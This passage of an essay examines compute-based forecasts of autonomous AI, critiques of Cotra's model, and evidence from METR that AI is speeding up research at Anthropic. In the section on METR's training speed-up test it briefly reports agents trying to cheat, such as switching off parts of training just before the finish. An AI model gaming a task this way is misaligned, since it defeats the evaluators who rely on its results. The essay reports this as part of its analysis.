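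The rate of algorithmic progress affects both the 2020 equivalent of Grok 4's training compute and how quickly later models approach the target.

| Algorithmic improvement per year | Grok 4 in 2020 terms | Years to $10^{33}$ | Years to $10^{36.5}$ | Years to $10^{41}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | $1.9\times10^{27}$ | 7 | 11 | 17 |
| 1.7-fold | $7\times10^{27}$ | 6 | 9 | 14 |
| 3-fold | $1.2\times10^{29}$ | 3 | 6 | 10 |
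| 10-fold | $5\times10^{31}$ | 1 | 3 | 5 |

The first rate is about what Cotra assumed. The second halves the compute needed for a given result every 16 months, which is the slow end of the range that *GATE* cites from earlier studies. The fast end, nine months, is about 2.5-fold a year. The tenfold rate is well inside the interval of 2 to 37 that Whitfill and colleagues gave for OpenAI's algorithms. If the tenfold rate were right, models would have passed $10^{33}$ in the spring of 2026.

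These figures illustrate how sensitive the dates are, and the later dates depend on growth that nobody could pay for. At *GATE*'s price, a dollar's worth of chips performs about $10^{18}$ operations a year, and hardware improves by about 27.5% a year. In the threefold row, a year-long training run would need chips costing about \$50 billion for the first target, \$3 trillion for the second and \$500 trillion for the third, which is nearly five times the world's annual output. Today's largest companies could afford \$50 billion, but reaching $10^{41}$ by 2035 is not feasible unless algorithms or chips improve much faster.

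The fivefold growth may not last. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page reported in November 2026 that compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. Training runs can grow faster than capacity for a while by using a bigger share of the chips or running for longer, but not indefinitely. If training compute also grew only 2.6-fold a year, the times in the threefold row would become 4, 8 and 13 years. Algorithmic progress may also have limits. One table in *GATE* caps total improvement from 2025 at a factor of $10^4$ (a later passage has $10^5$), and threefold progress a year would reach the lower cap in a little over eight years.

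Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* lets people do this sort of calculation with their own assumptions about investment, hardware, algorithms and the amount of compute required.

### What went wrong with the 2050 forecast

Cotra's own median date for a transformative model was around 2050, with only about an 8% chance of one before 2030. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that this median now looks about twenty years too late. The main reason he gives is that Cotra assumed algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, while the later figure is about 200%, or threefold.

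Alexander draws on a 2025 review by John Crox, which used Epoch AI's data to check a 2023 update of Cotra's model. Cotra had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year. It grew 10.7-fold, because real compute grew 3.6-fold and algorithms improved threefold. With the corrected figures, the updated model gives 2030. The 3.6-fold growth in real compute is slower than the fivefold growth Epoch AI gives for language models, and using the lower rate would delay the three dates in the threefold row by six to eighteen months.

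Cotra had warned that algorithmic progress was the part she had researched least. Her main source compared six image-recognition models from 2012 to 2019 and found that the compute needed to match the oldest one halved every 16 months, a 1.7-fold improvement each year. She then assumed slower progress for a transformative model, because researchers can't directly optimise a result nobody has achieved yet. On a logarithmic scale, this adjustment accounts for about a third of the error, and the source's estimate accounts for the rest. Alexander attributes the source's share to researchers having already found most of the easy efficiency gains on that old task, while frontier models still had plenty of room for improvement.

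The retrospective makes a good case that Cotra misjudged the speed of progress. It can't show that she was right about how much compute a transformative model needs, because nobody has trained one. Alexander notes that 2030 is in line with what forecasters now tend to expect, but their forecasts are also guesses.

Alexander is also wrong that METR's tests rule out the anchor based on horizons of seconds. He argues that AI can now complete tasks that take people hours, yet no transformation has followed. But METR measures how long a task takes a person, while Cotra's horizon length is about how much experience a model needs during training to show whether a change made it better or worse. Models that learned mostly by predicting the next token, with feedback at every step, can now do such tasks, which if anything makes it more plausible that short-horizon training is enough.

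### Do the bad guesses cancel out?

Alexander argues that the strangest anchors did little to distort the forecast, because the highest and lowest cancel out. Keeping only the most plausible anchor, a brain with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the result.

A critic replied in 2026 that averaging works only if the process behind the guesses is sound. If six people measure the same room, their errors tend to cancel. Cotra's anchors are more like measurements of six different rooms, and the relevant room may not be among them. The critic singles out the evolution anchor, in which nematodes account for nearly all the computation. The number of operations a worm's nervous system performs has no obvious bearing on how hard it is to build a mind, and a method that uses such a number deserves less trust in its other estimates.

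This is a fair criticism of the weights, but it matters less for the calculation of when a given amount of compute will be available, because that calculation doesn't depend on how the target was chosen.

The critic and Alexander also disagree about reasoning models. Alexander thinks their extra inference compute is too small a change to matter over a dozen orders of magnitude. The critic notes that GPT-5 probably used at most about ten times GPT-4's training compute, whereas each earlier generation used about a hundred times more than the one before. If so, much of the recent progress came from something Cotra's model left out. Others reply that extra inference soon costs more than hiring a person, so it can't substitute for training indefinitely. METR's training speed-up experiment fits this reply, since people were better value than the best agent beyond a certain budget.

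### Yudkowsky's objection

In 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, raised the more fundamental objection that brains and computers use arithmetic so differently that counting operations in one reveals little about what the other needs.

A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, so a brain can take no more than about 100 steps in sequence in half a second. The brain makes up for this by doing an enormous number of things at once. A computer chip can take billions of steps in sequence. A fast machine that does one thing at a time can imitate many slow ones working in parallel, but the reverse isn't generally possible. Neurons are also noisy and poor at exact arithmetic. Yudkowsky concluded that someone who understood intelligence well enough could build a human-level mind that uses fewer operations per second than a brain.

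In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the brain does about $10^{13}$ operations a second. He predicted that supercomputers would reach this speed by about 2010 and expected strong AI at around the same time. Supercomputers reached it in 2008, but strong AI did not arrive then. Among other things, the forecast did not account for the computation needed for training. A machine of that speed would have needed about 1,000 years to train GPT-3.

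Yudkowsky argues that the compute required depends on how much people know about building minds, and that almost nothing is known about this relationship. Carlsmith and Cotra could accept most of this, since Carlsmith estimated how much compute would be enough, not the minimum, and Cotra's estimate assumed the methods of 2020. The chips that train AI also do much of their work in parallel, so training doesn't make full use of how fast they can perform steps in sequence. But Yudkowsky's objection does undermine the use of biology to estimate training compute. A model learning from text isn't repeating a childhood or evolution, so it's unclear why it should need as much compute as either.

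He also expected that if the existing approach would take until the 2050s, researchers would find a better one first. Alexander accepts that this reasoning pointed towards earlier dates, but thinks the existing approach sped up instead.

### Might no amount be enough?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think there is "virtually no chance that scaling alone will lead to AGI". They argue that people have misunderstood what is predictable about scaling, that developers may be running out of high-quality text, and that the industry is under pressure to make models smaller. If they are right, no amount of compute would be enough to make a text model trained only by prediction fully autonomous.

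The first of these arguments is sound but limited. Scaling laws predict loss much better than they predict abilities, but being unable to predict an ability isn't a reason to think it will never appear. The argument about data is stronger, because all the large figures above depend on the assumption that the training text, or something as good, will exist.

Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is hard to test because nobody is trying to reach autonomy by scaling alone. Companies have added reinforcement learning, tools and longer reasoning while increasing training compute. If one of these systems became fully autonomous, they could still be right that scaling alone would have failed.

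### Is there a single number to find?

Better research may not narrow the range of $10^{28}$ to $10^{41}$ down to a single true requirement, because there may not be one. The question may be underspecified, like asking how much petrol it takes to drive to Edinburgh without saying where the journey starts or what sort of car it is.

The compute needed for autonomy depends on the training methods, and effective compute only partly accounts for them. It treats better algorithms as extra compute, at the same rate for every task and model size. Epoch AI lists this simplification among *GATE*'s limitations, and Alexander notes that measured rates of algorithmic progress differ by a factor of ten between easy and hard tasks. So $1.2\times10^{29}$ FLOP, Grok 4's compute "in 2020 terms", might not have produced an equivalent model with 2020 methods. Following GPT-3's recipe with that much compute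 might have produced a model with a very low loss that still couldn't keep to a task for an hour.

Two training runs that use the same amount of compute can also produce very different agents. For example, one developer might spend it all on web text while another sets aside a fifth for practice on programming tasks. A compute threshold that applies to one agent is therefore weak evidence about the other.

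Developers can also trade training compute for inference compute. In *GATE*, a model with training compute $C_T$ that uses $\iota$ times as much compute when it runs is as capable as one with

$$C_T\times\iota^{1/m}$$

of training compute, where $m$ is usually between 1 and 2. With $m=2$, running a model with 100 times more compute is worth ten times more training. *GATE*'s default maximum for $\iota$ is $10^5$, which is worth a factor of about 300. A task that needs $10^{36.5}$ FLOP of training could therefore also fall to a model trained with $10^{34}$, provided someone was willing to pay for it to think for a very long time. Companies seem to be moving in this direction, since Epoch AI's November figures also show capacity for running agents growing 4.6-fold in a year.

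Finally, outsiders no longer know how much compute the leading models use. Grok 4 was 17 months old in December 2026. If the fivefold trend has continued, the largest training run by then used about $5\times10^{27}$ FLOP, ten times as much as Grok 4, but no one has published a figure for it. A company could train a fully autonomous system without outsiders knowing how much compute it took.

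## Could crossing a threshold make progress feed on itself?

The forecasts so far have assumed that algorithms improve at a steady rate. That would change if AI did much of the work of improving them. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), I. J. Good considered the extreme case, a machine that could outdo the cleverest person at every kind of intellectual work. Designing machines is intellectual work, so this machine could design a better one, which could then design one better still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought people would never need to invent anything after the first such machine, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

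For an explosion, machines have to get better at research faster than research gets harder, without being held up by a shortage of something else, such as chips. A machine twice as good at design might face a problem three times as hard, since its predecessors will have found the easy improvements. Each new machine would then still be better than the last, but it would take longer to arrive. The machines don't need initiative, because an assistant with no goals of its own could drive the whole process if people kept asking it for a better assistant.

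### When the loop speeds up and when it fades

Suppose the first doubling of AI's capability takes 12 months, and each later doubling requires twice as much research as the one before. If each doubling also makes research $s$ times as fast, the $n$th doubling takes

$$T_n = 12\times\left(\frac{2}{s}\right)^{n-1}\ \text{months}.$$

| Research speed-up from each doubling | 2nd doubling | 5th doubling | 10th doubling |
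|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 15 months | 29 months | 89 months |
| 2-fold | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2.5-fold | 9.6 months | 4.9 months | 1.6 months |

In the bottom row, the waits shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into $12/(1-0.8)=60$ months. No real system could do that, so something the formula leaves out would have to intervene within five years. In the top row progress fades, even though every doubling makes research 60% faster. Showing that AI speeds up research is therefore not enough to show that an explosion is coming. (The formula also leaves out growth in chips and staff, which could keep progress going in the top row.)

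*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop more generally as a chain of elasticities, each of which is the percentage by which one thing rises when another rises by 1%. Progress accelerates if their product is greater than 1. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, splits the loop into three links: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. For example, if the three elasticities are 2, 0.5 and 0.8, the product is 0.8 and the loop fades. If the first rises to 3, the product is 1.2 and the loop accelerates. From a rough calculation with existing data, Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that the actual loop wasn't yet strong enough to sustain itself but seemed to be getting stronger.

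### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The most detailed evidence comes from METR, whose staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and staffing, and internal surveys, and held about 15 interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

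The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained points 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the change, since Anthropic's compute was growing no faster than before. METR guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff said that AI mostly assists them and makes few fully autonomous contributions, with some signs that this will soon change.

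The 1.9 estimate depends on how one analyses the scores. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that other reasonable choices give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. According to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), METR says the 1.4 may be lower because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

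Outsiders can't check the 80% because Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what drives the speed-up could give other developers a roadmap for going faster. That is a reasonable motive, but it leaves the public relying on METR's judgement. METR took no payment from Anthropic, and its team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. So it's unlikely that METR reached its conclusion just because it expected or wanted to.

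### Is AI really the cause?

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, that Anthropic's speed-up in late 2025 may just reflect the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning that OpenAI got a year earlier. OpenAI's pace of progress on Epoch AI's index also roughly doubled in 2024, when reasoning models appeared. Nobody credited coding agents with that speed-up, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough.

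METR partly agrees, since it thinks causes other than AI helped start the acceleration, but it claims that AI is now keeping it going. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains that a hiring spree or a research breakthrough might have started the speed-up but couldn't explain why it has lasted. But by nostalgebraist's account, OpenAI's faster pace lasted too, without much help from agents at the start. Duration alone therefore can't settle the question, and the evidence that might settle it is in the part that Anthropic redacted.

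The public data also fit more than one pattern. Another pseudonymous writer, dprkay (2026), replotted METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform*. The points were consistent with a sudden jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. A bigger model could have caused the jump without any feedback, but the faster progress afterwards would still need an explanation.

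OpenAI reports a smaller change. According to the Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI estimates that frontier progress since late 2024 has been 14 points a year. OpenAI's rate is about 17% higher, which is far less than a doubling, though the two figures cover different periods and come from different versions of the index.

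However, AI could be a major reason for the latest gains even if the pace of progress has stayed perfectly steady. In the middle row of the table above, each doubling of capability also doubles the speed of research, but the research keeps getting harder, so progress stays exactly as fast as before.

Some of the disagreement is about what "recursive self-improvement" means. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and says that Anthropic hasn't reached that point. By that definition, none of the evidence from Anthropic or OpenAI shows recursive self-improvement. In a broader sense, the term means that AI helps to build better AI, which then helps more. That has been happening for some time, and the dispute is about how strong the effect is.

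### How much faster are the researchers?

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out roughly how much:

1. Capability depends on training compute as well as algorithms. If the growth of compute hasn't changed, algorithms have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for total progress to double. Cotra uses 2 to 3, to allow for uncertainty about the doubling and AI's share in it.
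2. Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally and only labour has grown, labour has to increase by the square of that factor, or four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months the necessary increase is higher still, perhaps tenfold.

Cotra compares this to a bubble in which researchers live through ten days for every day outside. Anthropic's staff gave similar estimates in informal Slack polls, putting the speed-up from the latest model as high as 12-fold, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). But METR considered those answers very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

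A survey at OpenAI suggests a much smaller effect. OpenAI asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents, and the median answer was 40% of their team. If they are right, six people with agents do as much work as ten without, so agents multiply each person's work by about $1/0.6 = 1.7$. These answers are also only opinions, and OpenAI's agents may help less than Anthropic's. Still, people who thought agents made them ten times as productive should have been willing to give up far more of their team.

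Thomas Kwa of METR starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. If they used to spend half their time on other work, such as planning and reading results, and each piece of code still needed just as much of that work, even instant coding would only double the amount of code they produced. The eightfold rise suggests that the other work isn't such a strict limit. As METR's *Notes* summarise the argument, standard economic assumptions imply that coding agents alone have made individual researchers more than twice as productive.

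Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions. The weak point is how much the extra code helps. If a company can test more ideas but finds good ones about as often as before, much of the extra code adds little to progress.

### Can researchers do without more chips?

AI can multiply research labour much faster than anyone can build data centres. How far this helps depends on whether labour can replace compute. An economist would write the total research effort $R$ in terms of labour $L$ and experimental compute $E$ as

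$$R = \left(\tfrac12 L^{\rho}+\tfrac12 E^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho},\qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{1-\rho},$$

where $\sigma$, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one can replace the other. (The two halves mean that labour and compute start out equally important, which is only an assumption.) The table shows how much research effort grows if labour increases and compute stays the same.

| Elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
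|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 times the research | 30 times | No limit |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times | No limit |
| 0.8 | 2.7 times | 5.3 times | 16 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times | 2 times |

When $\sigma$ is below 1, a fixed supply of chips limits the pace of research, because even a million brilliant AI researchers would have to share them.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate $\sigma$ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. In one version of their model, labour replaces compute easily, but in the other, which assumes that experiments must grow along with the largest AI models, labour can hardly replace compute at all. Which version is closer to the truth depends on whether small experiments show what will work in a large AI model. If they do, clever researchers can make progress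 with few chips; otherwise, the necessary experiments take more compute with each new generation of AI models.

Davidson argues that METR's findings rule out the strictest views of how much compute limits progress. Anthropic seems to have doubled its pace without compute growing any faster, which would be impossible if extra labour made almost no difference. But compute could still become a limit later. With ten times the labour, the rows for $\sigma=1$ and $\sigma=0.8$ give 3.2 and 2.7 times the research, which are too close to tell apart with today's data. With unlimited labour, research has no ceiling if $\sigma$ is 1 but stops at 16 times its starting level if $\sigma$ is 0.8. Cotra's tenfold estimate can't help to choose between these values, because its second step already assumes that $\sigma$ is 1.

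METR found no sign of a serious bottleneck in compute, algorithms or data over the next 12 months. It isn't confident, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information.

### When an agent stops being worth the money

In July, METR (2026) tested what agents could do without people to speed up the training of a small language model. It measured each agent's "expenditure horizon", the budget beyond which a person is better value than the agent. The horizons for the six models ranged from \$0 to about \$3,300. The Decoder points out that people had put an estimated \$250,000 of work into the same problem.

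Running an agent twice helps less than one might hope. METR compares this to picking apples. An agent that can reach only the lower branches won't bring back twice as many apples if it goes out again with a second basket. The maintainer of the speed competition judged that about 70% of the agents' ideas were usable in principle, but that most were just adjustments to settings. He called one low-level optimisation from GPT-5.5 the "coolest one". The models also tried to cheat several times, such as by switching off parts of the training just before the finish.

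Experiments accounted for about 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, so even if the agents' labour had been free, most runs would have been only about 10% to 30% cheaper. METR thinks its set-up wasted compute, so better software could lower the experiments' share of the cost.

These results could still be consistent with a doubling at Anthropic, because the test covered agents working alone, while Anthropic's staff mostly use AI as an assistant. A good researcher can ignore an assistant's dull suggestions and keep the clever one. Stronger models have also appeared since the test. It is good evidence that the models of early summer 2026 couldn't take over this kind of research, but it provides little evidence about how much they helped people do it.

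### A threshold without a jump

The evidence looks more like a gradual rise in AI's contribution than a sudden jump. The mathematics does have a threshold, where the elasticities multiply to 1, but crossing it has no dramatic immediate effect. Successive doublings might take 12.2, 12.1, 11.9 and 11.6 months, and because benchmarks are noisy, it could take years to notice that the doubling times were shrinking. The threshold also doesn't correspond to a particular model size, since a company could cross it because experiments became cheaper, or fall back below it because good ideas became scarcer.

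Anthropic's experience shows how hard it is, even for a developer, to tell whether it has crossed such a threshold. Its safety policy sets one at roughly two years of progress in a single year, if AI is plausibly the reason. In its August risk report, Anthropic said its models hadn't reached the company's warning level. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July already had. In early November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the policy's two-years-in-one threshold. Cotra, who quotes the filing, concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already crossed it.

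People who accept METR's findings still disagree about what comes next. Cotra thinks that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Davidson treats the findings as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. Even if it doesn't, Davidson expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast. The distinction is useful because faster progress brings automation closer whether or not the acceleration can sustain itself afterwards.

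Feedback of any strength makes it harder to attach a fixed amount of compute to autonomy. Take the target of $10^{36.5}$ FLOP in 2020 terms, with Grok 4 in July 2025 as the starting point and training compute growing fivefold a year. The table shows what happens if algorithms improve threefold a year, or two or three times as fast as that. (Twice as fast means two threefold improvements in a year, which is ninefold.)

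| Algorithmic improvement per year | Years to reach the target | Actual compute of the training run |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 6.3 | $1.3\times10^{31}$ FLOP |
| 9-fold | 4.5 | $7\times10^{29}$ FLOP |
| 27-fold | 3.5 | $1.4\times10^{29}$ FLOP |

Doubling the pace of algorithmic progress brings the date forward by less than two years, but it cuts the actual compute by a factor of about 19. Tripling the pace cuts the compute by a factor of more than 90. That pace now depends partly on how useful existing models are to researchers, so an assistant that is far from fully autonomous can still reduce the compute that a fully autonomous system will need.
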